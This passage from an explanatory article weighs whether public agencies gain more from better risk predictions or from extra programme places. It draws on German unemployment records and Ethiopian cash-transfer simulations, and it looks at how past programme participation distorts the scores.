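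Ranking does not require an accurate estimate for every person, though. An agency only has to put most people on the right side of the cut-off, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Casacuberta and Hardt that finding a good allocation can take less data than estimating how effects vary. An agency can also use precise risk predictions without serving the highest-risk people first, as the most successful policy for the New York reminders did.

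This argument can hold even when the score is distorted, because the distortion may not change the order of the groups. In the first version of the example, even if everyone in the high-risk group had taken the course and nobody in the other group had, the recorded risks would be 58% and 50%, still in the same order. If an agency's programmes have had small effects, the uncorrected score may even be the better guide, because the correction discards participants' records and can add errors. But if a programme was both common and very effective in one group, the order can reverse, and the precision gained by keeping those records is then no advantage.

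### More places or better predictions

The last argument is that a mediocre risk score may be good enough, because an agency gets more for its money from extra places than from a better score. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* tests this on German records. Its model, trained on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, explained 15% of the variation in how long people who lost work in 2015 stayed unemployed, which is typical for such predictions. The 15% of jobseekers with the longest spells were roughly those unemployed for over a year. The table shows how many of them an agency would reach.

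| Places for | Reached by ranking on predicted duration | Reached by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of jobseekers | 28% | 10% |
| 25% | 56% | 25% |
| About 40% | 75% | 40% |

Over a wide range of budgets, adding places for another 10% of jobseekers reached more of these people than raising the explained variation from 15% to 25%. The paper's mathematical model suggests why this is common. Better prediction matters most when scores are hardly better than chance, or when they are nearly perfect and there are about as many places as people in need. Most real systems lie between these two cases. A decision tree four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper, lost between 1% and 8% of the complex model's value.

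These comparisons leave out costs. If adding places reaches twice as many additional people as improving predictions, it is the better purchase only if it costs less than twice as much. That is likely when a place is an hour with a caseworker, but less likely when it is a year of retraining.

A later study by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues divides the German data into five sets of inputs. Most of the benefit of prediction came from one set, a person's history with the employment agency. If each set cost as much as places for 5% of jobseekers, the best plan was to obtain the most informative data first and then expand the programme. But this history includes past participation in programmes and subsidised jobs, so earlier assignments can affect the score most directly through the most useful inputs.

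The advice also depends on how the agency defines need. The same study simulates cash transfers in Ethiopia, where surveying a household costs about $13 and a transfer is $100. When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the best plan was to expand surveys and transfers together. When the goal gave more weight to the poorest households, the best plan was to spend much of the initial budget on surveys. An employment service that considers two years of unemployment much worse than 13 months may similarly have more reason to invest in prediction.

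Both German analyses count how many people a programme reaches rather than how many it helps, so the case for expansion holds only if the programme works. Adding places on courses like those for Swiss job seekers in 2003, which taught job search, would increase long-term unemployment.

Past programmes may have distorted these figures too, since the researchers tested their models on recorded spells. But this distortion strengthens the case for adding places rather than improving prediction, because a model that fits the records more closely also reproduces the distortion more closely. Even with a perfect model of the records, people like Maria would still score 58% and people like Jonas 60%, so she would still miss out if only one place were left, while a second place would reach them both.
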